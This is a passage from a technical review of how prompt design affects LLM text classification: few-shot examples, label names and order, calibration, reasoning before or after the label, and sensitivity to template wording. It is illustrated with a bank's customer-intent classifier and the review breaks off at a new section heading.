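Gemini and GPT-4o-mini gave a readable label every time, with or without examples, and their small gains from examples could be due to chance. Llama 3.1 8B gained 34 points from one example, which Dwivedi and Soni attribute to the model learning the format. The other two Llama models did best with no examples. Examples also lowered accuracy in the hallucination-detection experiment by Allen and colleagues.

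The prompts with one, two or three examples could not show all four labels, which may explain why Llama 3.3 70B did worst there. Dwivedi and Soni also used one fixed set of examples, sorted by class, so the last examples before the article always had the same label. Either choice could have biased the answers, and may have caused Llama 3.1 8B's collapse with eight examples. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested the instruction-tuned version of that model on the same news collection, drawing new random examples for each article, and the model scored 85.6% with eight examples.

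### Do examples reduce invalid answers?

Few experiments report validity rates both with and without examples. Dwivedi and Soni do so in detail for one model, Llama 3.3 70B, but their figures are hard to trust because they depend heavily on the parser. With their first parser, 19.5% of the model's answers were unreadable without examples and 76% were unreadable with five. With a second parser, the figures were 0% and 2%.

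The paper says that its first parser could not find a label inside a sentence, and it quotes an answer that ends with "World". But the printed code searches for each label anywhere in the answer, so it would have found that word. The quoted answer is also longer than the 20 tokens the models could write. The second parser adds only variant spellings of Science/Technology, which was the right label for 51 of the 200 articles. If the first parser required an exact match, adding examples to the prompt made the model much less likely to answer with only a label, which is the opposite of what people expect examples to do.

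The other evidence is thin:

- Milios, Reddy and Bahdanau (2023), in *In-Context Learning for Text Classification with Many Labels*, say that few answers fell outside the label list and that their number shrank as they added examples, but they give no counts.
- Krishna Kumar found that without examples, up to 12.9% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers matched no label. He left unreadable answers out of the accuracy figures and gives no such rate for prompts with examples.
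- Wu and colleagues dropped Gemma 2B because it failed to give a listed label up to 58.94% of the time. They don't say how the rate changed with the number of examples.
- Pourhanifeh and colleagues' small test, with six texts, pointed in both directions depending on the chat template.

Long label lists are one reason for the gap in experiments with examples in the prompt. *Text Classification in the LLM Era* (2025) did not include examples in its prompts because some of its datasets had too many labels. It found that some open models added explanations to as many as 10% of their answers, even when software controlled the output structure.

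Because these counts are missing, the reported scores can understate the benefit of examples. On the news articles, Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.0% without examples, but that score covers only the 87.1% of answers that Krishna Kumar's program could read. The model therefore labelled about 66% of all the articles correctly ($0.871 \times 76.0\%$). If eight examples made every answer readable, the gain was about 19 points instead of 10.

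### The label names

With 77 intents, a prompt with one example of each is long, and most of the examples are irrelevant to the message being classified. Milios and colleagues instead searched a store of labelled messages and put only the 20 most similar to the new message in the prompt, which therefore contained at most 20 of the 77 labels. The search used embeddings, so it could match messages with similar meanings but different words. The model could generate any text, and the software replaced its answer with the closest real label.

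With ten stored messages per intent, Llama 2 70B scored 90.6% on Banking77, compared with 88.4% for a conventional classifier trained on the same messages. Copying the label of the single most similar message scored 85.4%, so the search for similar messages accounts for much of the accuracy.

Milios and colleagues tested how much label names matter by replacing every label with "Class 1", "Class 2" and so on. They used HWU64, a collection of requests with 64 intents, and GoEmotions, which sorts online comments by emotion. Accuracy fell for every model. On HWU64, it started lower but still rose at a similar pace as examples were added. The loss was much larger on GoEmotions, probably because a label like "Class 9" gives no information about how gratitude differs from admiration.

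Wu and colleagues got a similar result with Mistral-7B. With two classes, the labels 0 and 1 did as well as "benign" and "illicit" once the prompt had 32 examples. With 13 classes, meaningful names did better at every number of examples they tried.

More descriptive label names can also improve accuracy. *Dynamic Label Name Refinement for Few-Shot Dialogue Intent Classification* (2024) had a model rewrite the label names in the retrieved examples before it classified the message. Accuracy rose by 0.9 to 4.0 points on HWU64 and Banking77, with the largest gain for the smallest model.

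A more serious problem for the bank is that its template has no example labelled card_late. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) tested the effect of omitting a label from the examples. The prompts were bare pairs, such as "barks, fetches sticks: dog", with four possible animals. When the eight examples included all four, three small models recognised 78% to 92% of the dog descriptions. When the examples showed only cats, birds and fish, the models recognised 1%, 44% and 46%.

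Liu concludes that a model treats the labels in the examples as the complete list of possible answers. His main evidence is an experiment with nonsense labels such as "foo" and "vex", which received 42% to 67% of the probability while "dog" received under 0.2%. The omitted-label result is better evidence, because in the four-animal test the right word already had a probability of 0.2% or less before the models saw any examples. The nonsense labels therefore did not necessarily lower it.

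The effect on the bank's classifier is probably weaker, because the models tested were base models and the bank's prompt lists all three labels before the examples. Adding one card_late message to the template is still an easy precaution.

### The share and order of the labels

If the bank adds four more card_lost messages to the prompt because it has plenty of them, the model may answer card_lost too often. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) found that GPT-3 favoured both labels that were frequent in the examples and labels that came near the end. After three positive film reviews and one negative one, a small version of GPT-3 labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative because the negative example came last. Changing only the order of four examples could move accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%.

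Their remedy, contextual calibration, measures the model's bias toward certain labels by replacing the customer's message with the content-free text "N/A" and recording each label's probability $c_k$. It then divides each label's probability $p_k$ for a real message by $c_k$ and picks the label with the largest result.

| Label | Real message, $p_k$ | "N/A", $c_k$ | $p_k / c_k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
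| card_late | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| card_lost | 0.35 | 0.20 | 1.75 |
| transfer_failed | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

Here the answer changes from card_late to card_lost. The method raised average accuracy by up to 30 points for GPT-3 and GPT-2. It assumes that every label should be equally likely for an empty message, so it may overcorrect at a bank where most messages are about late cards.

Later work found that order matters less with larger models and more examples. When Wu and colleagues shuffled the examples in the two-class task, the standard deviation of F1 was 0.048 with eight examples and 0.006 with 64. But when they grouped the examples by class, Mistral-7B was still biased towards the class whose examples were nearest the new text.

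In Liu's tests, six base models had 0% to 12% accuracy on dog descriptions when all eight examples in the prompt were labeled "cat". After calibration, accuracy was still 40 points lower than with balanced examples. Placing a single "dog" example last raised one model's accuracy from 0% to 100%, but placing it first had no effect. When Liu used the chat template of an instruction-tuned Llama model, the accuracy gap between balanced and one-sided examples shrank to 18 points, so the bank's model may be less affected.

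The same bias can be useful. Milios and colleagues got better results when they put the most similar message last, next to the new one, than when they put it first. OPT 13B gained 12 points on Banking77 from this change, and the much larger LLaMA 65B gained less than 3.

### The rule

Min and colleagues found that replacing the correct labels in the examples with random ones from the label list lowered accuracy by only 0 to 5 points. They argued that the models already knew from training which reviews are positive, and that the examples mainly showed them the format, the kind of text and the label names. When they used random English words as labels instead, models that predict the label from the text lost 5 to 16 points.

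Milios and colleagues disagree, at least for tasks with many labels. In their tests on intent classification, shuffling the labels among the retrieved messages reduced accuracy more than any other change, and the loss grew with the number of examples. Larger models lost more, perhaps because they are better at picking up the shuffled pairings. Accuracy stayed well above chance, so the models were still using what they knew about the label names.

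The two results are compatible because Min and colleagues mostly used short label lists and random examples, whereas a retrieved example is often nearly identical to the new message, so a wrong label on it is very misleading. Milios and colleagues also replaced the retrieved messages with others that had the same labels but were less similar to the new message. This lowered accuracy on HWU64 and made almost no difference on GoEmotions, so similar examples are more useful for some tasks than others.

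Random labels contain no rule to learn. A stricter test is to flip the labels consistently, so that every positive review is labelled negative. The table shows Krishna Kumar's accuracy figures for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, all measured against the true labels.

| Task | No examples | Eight correct examples | Eight flipped examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 2 labels | 90.4% | 92.5% | 47.4% |
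| News topics, 4 labels | 76.0% | 85.6% | 43.9% |
| Does one sentence follow from another, 3 labels | 60.2% | 74.8% | 53.9% |
| Do two questions mean the same, 2 labels | 40.6% | 78.4% | 71.6% |

The true label and the flipped one are always different, so no answer could match both. Krishna Kumar's finding that none did is therefore not evidence that small models cannot learn a flipped rule. With two labels, an accuracy of 47.4% means that 52.6% of the answers followed the flipped examples, so the model partially learned the rule. Oddly, in the last row, even flipped examples raised accuracy by 31 points. Perhaps the model chose one answer too often without examples, and seeing both labels corrected this.

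Models seem to learn a flipped rule when given enough examples. In the two-class task, Wu and colleagues found that Mistral-7B did about as well with "benign" and "illicit" swapped as with the normal names once it had 32 or more examples. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) also found that all the models it tested could learn flipped labels from examples. If the bank uses a category name in an unusual way, a handful of examples probably won't override the ordinary meaning, and renaming the category may be easier.

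### What the examples leave out

Examples can also lower accuracy on kinds of text that they don't cover, even if they include every label. Wu and colleagues tested this by removing one type of illicit promotion at a time from the 64 examples. For paid promotion and search-engine spam, Mistral-7B caught 72.6% of cases with no examples, 62.7% when the examples showed only other types of illicit promotion, and 91.8% when they included a few of this type. But for more than half of the types, leaving out a type's examples lowered the share caught by less than 6 points.

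Retrieval by similarity has a related weakness with labels such as "neutral". GoEmotions has 1,605 neutral test comments, but "neutral" was among the three most common labels in the retrieved examples for only 9% of them. Neutral comments have little in common except the absence of emotion. An escape label would probably have the same problem, so every prompt should include a few examples of it, added by hand.

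### Examples and schemas in healthcare feedback

Choo and Hong (2026), in *Modulating Multi-Label Tendency in Zero-Shot LLM Coding*, used two open models, Magistral and Qwen3, to sort 1,441 comments from users of a clinical support system in South Korean hospitals. The models gave each comment a main domain and, if appropriate, a second one, choosing from seven domains that included technology and organisation. Without examples in the prompt, Magistral gave no second domain for 96% of comments and Qwen3 gave none for 54%.

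Examples are a limited remedy because seven domains make 42 ordered pairs, too many to illustrate in a prompt. In a pilot, examples that paired technology with organisation made the model use that pair too often. The researchers then gave Magistral three sets of examples. Of the comments it placed under technology, it assigned 28.1% to the user interface and features with the smallest set and 52.9% with the fullest. The researchers did not compare these answers with human labels, so it is unclear which set gave the most accurate results, but a hospital would draw different conclusions depending on the set.

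They then changed the schema so that the model had to list every relevant domain before choosing the main one. The software used the second domain on the list as the second label.

| Comments with a single label (%) | Magistral | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard schema | 96.0 | 54.1 |
| Standard schema with two added instructions | 79.8 | 22.6 |
| List-first schema | 39.9 | 0.6 |
| List-first schema with the same two instructions | 19.1 | 0.0 |

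The largest falls, from 96% to 19% and from 54% to 0%, therefore came from prompts that combined the schema with two extra instructions: to look for words such as "because" and "but" that connect two domains, and to treat a single domain as rare. The prompt for the new schema also set a low threshold, with any domain to be included if its relevance was at least 2 out of 10. This may account for part of the effect that Choo and Hong attribute to the order of the fields.

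These figures measure how often the models gave one label, but Choo and Hong did not measure whether the labels were right. Human coders gave a single label to between 16.7% and 41.3% of the 150 comments they read. If those comments are typical, at least 240 of the 1,441 needed only one label, and Qwen3 gave all of them a second label. One comment consisted only of "XAI" (explainable AI) and still received two domains.

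Magistral's answers could also be wrong, even though its 19.1% is within the human range. Suppose 20 of 100 comments need one label, and a model gives one label to 20 other comments instead. Its rate matches the human rate, but 40 comments have the wrong number of labels. To find out whether the new schema is more accurate, the researchers would have to compare the model's labels with the human ones comment by comment.

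## Experiments on asking for reasoning

The bank's template asks for one sentence of reasons before the intent, a form of chain-of-thought prompting. The model may choose a better label if it first works out what the message is about. But a longer answer also mentions more categories that the parser can pick up by mistake, and a model that has just written "the card is delayed" may go on to invent the label card_delayed.

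### Reason first or label first

These two answers contain the same information:

```
{"reason": "The new card has not arrived.", "label": "card_late"}
{"label": "card_late", "reason": "The new card has not arrived."}
```

The model writes from left to right, so in the upper answer the label depends on the reason $R$ as well as the prompt $x$:

$$P(\text{label} \mid x) = \sum_R P(R \mid x)\, P(\text{label} \mid x, R).$$

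In the lower answer, the model writes the label before the reason, so the reason can only justify a choice already made. The request for a reason can still affect the label, because it is part of $x$. In diffusion language models, the subject of *Thinking Out of Order* (2026), a reason placed after the label can also affect it, because these models don't have to settle their text in reading order.

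*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) tested putting the reasoning after the answer on school mathematics problems, and the models did about as well as they did with no reasoning. The order can also change without anyone noticing. GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer first in every JSON-mode reply to the letter puzzle used by Tam and colleagues. A program that reads fields by name accepts either order, so the bank should check the order in some raw answers.

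Asking a model for reasons before its judgement can change the judgement substantially. In *LLM as a Scorer* (2024), researchers had models rate 25 sets of dialogues ten times each. GPT-4's average score was 3.13 when it gave only a score in JSON, 3.26 when it gave the score and then reasons, and 5.34 when it gave the reasons first. For another model, order made little difference: it averaged 7.69 with the score first and 7.54 with the reasons first. These averages don't show which order produces better ratings.

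In *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*, Elbakian and Carton (2025) did measure accuracy. They had GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro label 300 texts from each of five datasets and support each label with exact quotes from the text. The table shows GPT-4's results.

| GPT-4, accuracy (%) | No quotes | Label, then quotes | Quotes, then label | No valid quote (quotes first) |
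|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 89.3 | 89.7 | 86.1 | 2.0 |
| Scientific claims | 84.3 | 87.0 | 83.3 | 0.3 |
| Personal attacks | 77.7 | 79.0 | 74.3 | 0.0 |
| Treatment comparisons | 80.9 | 87.0 | 88.8 | 40.3 |
| Health claims | 73.3 | 83.5 | 78.3 | 15.3 |

GPT-4 did better with the label first on four of the five datasets, but the order made no significant difference for Gemini. Most of the apparent gain from quotes on the last two datasets also appears when the quotes come after the label, too late to influence it. The 88.8% figure excludes answers without a valid quote, so it covers only 179 of the 300 articles.

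Picking out a quote involves little reasoning, and it may not help the model much. Even so, the experiment means the bank can't assume that putting the reason first will raise accuracy.

### Which tasks benefit

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, searched 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared step-by-step reasoning with direct answers, in 1,218 experiments. Reasoning raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on tasks that manipulate symbols, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with reasoning and 56.1 without. In their own tests of 14 models, up to 95% of the gain from reasoning on MMLU exam questions came from items with an equals sign in the question or the answer.

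Such averages may understate what reasoning adds, because models often reason when asked not to. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) found in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* that 16 of 20 published comparisons did nothing to stop the model from writing out its working in the "direct" condition. When they told 29 open models to give only the final answer, the models still wrote more than 16 tokens for 32% to 43% of the questions, depending on the benchmark.

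The researchers then forced direct answers by writing the opening of the answer for the model and cutting off its output after 16 tokens. On competition mathematics, chain-of-thought raised the score of the commercial model Qwen4-Max, with its reasoning mode off, by 2.7 points over the direct answers it gave when asked and by 16.0 over the forced ones. Sprague and colleagues checked that direct answers came early in their own experiments, but not in the published comparisons they collected.

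This matters less for classification if reasoning adds little there. Guo, Zhang and Qin (*TextReasoningBench*, 2026) tested whether it does with nine models on five datasets, using a prompt that required exactly one label from the list. The table shows the average change in F1 when they added "Let's think step by step".

| Task | Labels | Four small models | Five large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 4 | +3.5 | +0.8 |
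| Question types | 6 | −6.1 | +1.0 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 2 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Irony in tweets | 2 | +8.2 | −0.4 |
| Sarcasm in tweets | 2 | +7.5 | +1.3 |

The small models' gains on irony and sarcasm come from Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-8B. Without reasoning, they labelled only 29% and 32% of the sarcasm tweets correctly, worse than a coin toss, so they must have leaned heavily towards the wrong label. Reasoning raised their accuracy to 50% and 59%, but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's F1 on the same tweets by 10 points.

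More elaborate methods usually cost much more for little benefit. For example, tree-of-thought, which has the model explore several lines of reasoning and keep the best, cut GPT-4o-mini's F1 on news topics from 82.8 to 48.0.

Asking for reasoning doesn't seem to help with specialist labels either. Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, gave four models the guidelines that human experts had used in finance, law and biomedicine. Reasoning lowered each model's average accuracy by 0.4 to 1.7 points, and accuracy fell in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. With 200 texts per dataset, such small losses could be due to chance, but a large gain would have been visible.

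### Explanations and invalid labels

Few of these experiments distinguish wrong labels from invalid ones. The experiment by Atreja and colleagues does, and half of its prompts asked for an explanation. In each cell, the first figure is for prompts without that request and the second is for prompts with it. The last column is again an estimate from the other two.

| Model and task | Valid answers (%) | Accuracy of valid answers (%) | Right among all texts (%) |
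|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B, headlines | 38.8 → 63.9 | 31.2 → 41.9 | 12 → 27 |
| PaLM 2, sentiment | 77.9 → 91.7 | 50.3 → 55.7 | 39 → 51 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, rumours | 100.0 → 99.6 | 59.6 → 63.7 | 60 → 63 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, headlines | 92.5 → 95.8 | 67.0 → 54.9 | 62 → 53 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, sentiment | 100.0 → 98.2 | 46.1 → 36.2 | 46 → 36 |

Asking for an explanation made Falcon-7B and PaLM 2 more likely to give a listed label on most tasks. GPT-3.5 Turbo already gave one almost every time, and its accuracy on sentiment fell by 10 points because it chose neutral too often. It labelled 20% of the film reviews neutral without an explanation and 54% with one, while human raters had chosen neutral for 18%. The parser deleted everything after the word "explanation", which suggests that the label usually came first. If so, the request for an explanation caused the shift towards neutral, since the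 model chose the label before writing the explanation.

Long reasoning can have the opposite effect on validity. *Brief Is Better* (Qi, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-1.5B on 200 requests, each with two to four software tools to choose from. The model reasoned for up to a fixed number of tokens, then had to name a tool and its inputs in JSON.

| Reasoning limit (tokens) | Right tool | Wrong tool from the list | Invented tool |
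|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.5% | 30.5% | 3.0% |
| 32 | 96.0% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| 128 | 80.5% | 10.5% | 8.5% |
| 256 | 52.5% | 28.0% | 18.0% |
| 512 | 46.0% | 32.5% | 20.0% |

A sentence or so of reasoning nearly eliminated wrong choices, but after 256 tokens the model was less accurate than with no reasoning. It also invented a tool in almost a fifth of its answers, such as photosynthesis.process for a question about the weather. Qi attributes this to worse reasoning. But the model never ended its reasoning before the limit, so it may instead have finished with the question and drifted to other subjects. Phi-3-mini, which ended its reasoning on its own 68% of the time with a 256-token limit, lost accuracy more gradually and remained more accurate than it was without reasoning.

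Qi also tried a prompt that made the model begin its reasoning by naming a tool. The model stopped inventing tools, and accuracy was the same as with 32 tokens of free reasoning. The model did no reasoning before this choice, so some of the benefit of short reasoning may come from naming the tool in plain text before writing JSON.

### Models with built-in reasoning

Many newer models have a thinking mode, in which they write reasoning in a separate block before the visible answer, so the label can depend on reasoning even if it comes first in the JSON. The prompt in Huang and Wang (2026), *Task Complexity Matters*, asked for JSON with the sentiment before the explanation. They ran seven open models with thinking on and off, using from 0 to 50 examples. The table shows averages across the seven models.

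| Task | Labels | Change in F1, no examples | Change in F1, best number of examples | Slowdown, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 2 | +0.5 | −0.3 | 2.5 to 12 times |
| Product reviews | 5 | +0.5 | −3.0 | 1.8 to 20 times |
| Emotions in comments | 27 | +4.3 | +3.4 | 5 to 26 times |

Thinking helped mainly with the 27 emotions, where labels such as disappointment and sadness are close in meaning. On clearly positive film reviews, Huang and Wang saw thinking models bring up minor complaints, such as a weak subplot, and occasionally change the label because of them. The three datasets also differ in subject and length, so the number of labels may not be the only reason the results differ. For the bank, the emotion task is probably the nearest comparison, since many of the 77 intents in Banking77 differ only slightly.

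Reasoning doesn't always help when the list of labels is very long. *Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding* (2025) tested the thinking mode of Qwen3 models that assigned medical codes to German tumour diagnoses. Accuracy didn't improve and often fell, and in some cases the models gave more invalid codes. Thinking also made the models more than 100 times slower, so the paper tested it on only a tenth of the data. The model probably needs to remember the code for this task, and reasoning can't supply it.

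The bank may not be able to choose whether the model reasons, because the flagship models of three leading developers no longer accept requests with reasoning switched off, according to Ariel and colleagues.

### Do the reasons help people find errors?

Even if reasons don't improve the labels, a clerk could read them to decide which labels to trust. But the written reasons may have played no part in the model's choice. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) tested for this by cutting the reasoning off after each sentence and having the model answer from what was left. If the model already gives its final answer after the first sentence, the later sentences didn't change it. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, or planted a mistake in it that implied the opposite answer, and found that models often settled on an answer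 before writing the reasoning on the tasks tested.

Such a reason could still help if wrong labels tended to come with visibly bad reasons, but user studies give little support for that. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Links to sources raised reliance on correct answers and lowered it on incorrect ones. People also trusted wrong answers less when the explanation contradicted itself. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) lists several earlier studies in which explanations increased agreement with a model whether or not it was right.

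The same thing can happen during labelling. In *Prompting in the Dark* (2025), people who wrote and revised prompts for a labelling task sometimes moved their own labels closer to the model's after reading its explanations. They still wanted the explanations, and one participant said they had helped with revising the rules. The bank should therefore hide the explanations from anyone who labels messages to measure the classifier's accuracy, and show them to the engineer who rewrites the definitions.

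Exact quotes are easier to check than free-text explanations. Elbakian and Carton give an invented example in which a model removes a comment about "great barbecue" as a personal attack because it contains a swear word. An explanation that the comment "uses the word" sounds convincing, but the full quote makes the mistake obvious. Software can also confirm that a quote occurs in the message.

In one experiment, GPT-4 judged whether comments were personal attacks and quoted evidence from them. Its quotes matched the evidence that people had marked with an F1 of 0.85 when its label was right and 0.15 when it was wrong. However, people had marked evidence only in attacks, so any quote from a harmless comment counted as wrong. On reading comprehension, the gap was much smaller (0.71 against 0.59), and Gemini showed no gap.

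A contradiction between the reason and the label may be the most useful signal. Pourhanifeh and colleagues treated such answers as invalid, along with answers where a model gave one set of labels and then revised it. The bank could send both kinds to a clerk instead of keeping the last label.

### Free reasoning, then a constrained label

If the bank wants reasoning, the best-supported approach is to let the model reason without a mask and apply the mask only to the label. Nguyen and colleagues' proof covers this case because the mask doesn't change the reasoning. In Xu and Bouyarmane's tests, the mask usually raised accuracy when the model had reasoned first. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) argues that a mask over the whole answer can reject sound reasoning because of a small fault in its form.

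Qi's tests produced one contrary result. Qwen2.5-7B scored 82.5% after 32 tokens of free reasoning but 63.5% when the software also forced it to choose a tool from the list. According to the proof, a mask on the name alone shouldn't lower the score by 19 points, so the forced choice probably changed something else, such as the text around the name.

*Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (2026) describes software that leaves the reasoning free and turns the mask on at the marker that closes it. If the model never starts a reasoning block, the marker never appears and the label stays unconstrained. The fix is to permit only a listed answer or the opening of a reasoning block at the first step. If the model runs out of tokens while still reasoning, the answer is empty with or without the mask, as happened in Verma's first run with Qwen3-8B. Qi's method avoids this by ending the reasoning at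 the limit and then asking for the answer.

The cost depends mostly on how much the model writes. Suppose the bank's prompt has 600 tokens, a label has 4, and an output token costs five times as much as an input token.

| Arrangement | Cost relative to a label alone |
|---|---|
| Masked label alone | 1.0 |
| 32 tokens of reasoning, then the label | 1.3 |
| 150 tokens of reasoning, then the label | 2.2 |
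| 150 tokens of reasoning, then the label in a second call | 3.4 |
| 1,000 tokens of built-in reasoning, then the label | 9.1 |

The second call costs extra because the model must reread the prompt and its own reasoning. Built-in reasoning can cost even more. In *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), reasoning made up a median of 94.7% of the cost of runs that used it, which implies that the same runs would have cost about a nineteenth as much without it. Those runs included hard science questions, and classifying a customer message should take less reasoning.

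The bank could save money by having the model reason only about messages it is unsure of. Qi tested this idea by measuring how evenly the model spread its probability over the tools before reasoning. The measure only weakly predicted which requests would benefit from reasoning, and no cut-off did better than allowing 32 reasoning tokens for every request.

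## Sweeps over many prompt templates

If researchers compare one prompt that assigns a role with one that doesn't, they can't tell whether a gain comes from the role or from incidental differences in wording. They can separate the two with a sweep, testing many templates on the same task and texts with the same model.

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) was an early sweep that changed only formatting, such as separators, spacing and capital letters. The accuracy of open models such as Llama moved by up to 76 points, according to *Robust LLM-based Column Type Annotation via Prompt Augmentation with LoRA Tuning* (Meng, Cao and Pottinger, 2025). The typical change was smaller, and the models are now old.

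Meng and colleagues give a milder example from their task, labelling table columns. For a column containing "on-schedule", one system answered "Status Type" to one instruction and "Date" to a shorter one with the same meaning. Both labels were on the list, so a parser would accept either.

### Spread and flips

Researchers usually measure template sensitivity by the spread of accuracy across templates, given as a range or a standard deviation. This spread can be small even when many labels change. Suppose two templates each label 800 of the bank's 1,000 messages correctly. If each is wrong on a different 200, their accuracy is identical but 400 messages get a different label. Researchers therefore also need to count flips, meaning texts whose label changes with the template.

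Label flips matter most when someone adds up the labels. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reports a test that reworded a prompt about investors without changing its meaning. Replacing words with synonyms moved the annotations by only 3.2 points, which could be chance. Turning verbs into nouns moved them by 16.5 points, and the version with rearranged clauses differed from the other versions by 8.4 to 28.1 points.

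*What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) found prompt sensitivity mainly in interpretive tasks, where the label depends more on where a category's boundary lies than on facts. Similarly, Nakamura and colleagues found that templates usually disagreed most on texts that also divided the human coders. Halterman and Keith had earlier seen labels change when only the order of the categories changed.

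### Templates that leave out the task

Many sweeps used templates that never state the task. A sentiment template might give a review followed by "All in all, the film was", and the software then compares the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next word. Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, tested how much of the measured sensitivity comes from not stating the task.

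The researchers tested ten minimal templates and ten with an instruction and a list of labels, on three classification tasks and four sets of multiple-choice questions. They used base and instruction-tuned versions of five models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. They scored every template both by comparing the probabilities of the labels and by searching up to 50 tokens of generated text for exactly one label.

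With minimal templates, the label probabilities ranged from about $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-31}$. The software picks the most probable label, but differences between such small probabilities may mean very little. On the multiple-choice questions, adding an instruction cut the spread across templates from 20–30 points to 2–3 but raised average accuracy by only about 3 points.

The results for classification were less clear. On news topics, the instruction templates did worse than the minimal ones for every model, and with two of the Llama models they sometimes did worse on all three classification tasks. Pecher and colleagues suspect that the models had seen some of the data in training, or that base models handle long instructions badly. The multiple-choice results therefore support their main conclusion, that missing instructions cause much of the sensitivity, better than the classification results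 do.

Instructions helped more when the models had to write an answer. With minimal templates, accuracy was often no better than random guessing because the models continued the review. The instruction templates gave more consistent results, though accuracy was lower than with label probabilities. The bank reads written answers, so leaving out the label list is riskier for it than for a researcher who compares probabilities.

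Adding two examples per class improved results most consistently, especially with an instruction-tuned model. Contextual calibration, which divides by the probabilities for an empty message, worked almost as well. On Llama-3.1-8B, calibration scored up to 1.5 points higher than adding examples did on film reviews, but up to 8 points lower on news topics.

Pecher and colleagues also found that templates with higher label probabilities tended to be more accurate. The correlation was 0.76 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.53 for Llama-3.2-3B and 0.34 for Llama-2-13B. A bank that runs its own model could use these probabilities to discard poor templates before labelling any messages, but the correlations for Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-2-13B are too low to identify the best template.

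The largest published swings are poor predictors for the bank's template because it already has an instruction, a label list and examples. However, other researchers have found large effects even with complete instructions, though often after bigger changes to the prompt.

### Why models react to the template

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, looked at what a template changes inside the calculation. They hid some of the words in a multiple-choice question and recorded $v$, the log-odds that the model gives the right answer. The **interaction** of two words is the effect they have together beyond what each has alone:

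$$I_{ab} = v(a, b) - v(a) - v(b) + v(\text{neither}).$$

The same idea extends to larger groups of words. One question asked which animal does not lay eggs, and changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the template turned the model's right answer into a wrong one. The interaction of "lay" and "eggs" fell only from 0.62 to 0.61, but the interaction of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06.

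Their measure compares each important interaction under two templates, $T$ and $T'$:

$$\frac{|I_T - I_{T'}|}{(|I_T| + |I_{T'}|)/2}.$$

This score is 0 if nothing changes and 2 if the interaction changes sign. The two interactions above score 0.03 and 2. A model's sensitivity is the average score over interactions, questions and pairs of templates.

Across 50 open models, Qin and colleagues found four factors that lower this measure: training to follow instructions, more parameters, examples in the prompt, and a dense design, in which every token passes through the whole network rather than a selected part of it. However, most interactions changed substantially even when the model's answer stayed the same. So a model can score badly on the measure without changing many labels, and the bank would learn more from counting the changed labels.

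Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer a geometric explanation. In an image classifier, pictures of the same class tend to move closer together as they pass through the layers. Liu and Chu found that language models do the opposite with two prompts that mean the same thing. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between their internal representations grew from almost 0 to about 70 across the layers. If $h$ is the representation of a prompt and $\pi$ the probability of the right next token, then approximately

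$$|\Delta \log \pi| \leq \|\nabla_h \log \pi\| \cdot \|\Delta h\|,$$

so a larger distance $\|\Delta h\|$ leaves room for a larger difference in the output.

A large distance between two prompts' internal representations allows the answers to differ but doesn't cause them to, and the approximation is reliable only when the distance is small. Liu and Chu provide better evidence by forcing the distance to zero at one layer, which made the models less sensitive to the prompt. But making the representations identical should bring the answers closer whatever originally caused the difference. They used 12 templates and models of up to 4 billion parameters, some as old as GPT-2. They also found that the template typically influenced next-token scores more than the question did.

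### Four levels of detail in Bangla

Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?*, tested 17 models on sorting Bangla comments into six labels, such as harassment, propaganda and not hateful. For the comments about gender, they used four prompts: a simple instruction, several sentences stating the goal, a bulleted list, and instructions with examples. They report that the models were very sensitive to small changes in the prompt. Unlike Qin and colleagues, they did not find that larger models were consistently steadier.

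The four prompts contain different information, so differences between their results don't measure sensitivity to wording alone. The scoring doesn't measure stability either. To get the top score, a model needs an F1 above 50% with the simplest prompt, 60% with the second, 70% with the third, and 80% with the most detailed. A model that scored 75% with all four prompts would miss the top score, while one that rose from 51% to 81% could get it.

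Hasan and colleagues also varied the annotator's identity in the role instruction, for example from female to male, and treated a changed label as a sign of bias. The bank could run the same check on its own role instruction.

### When the template changes a study's conclusion

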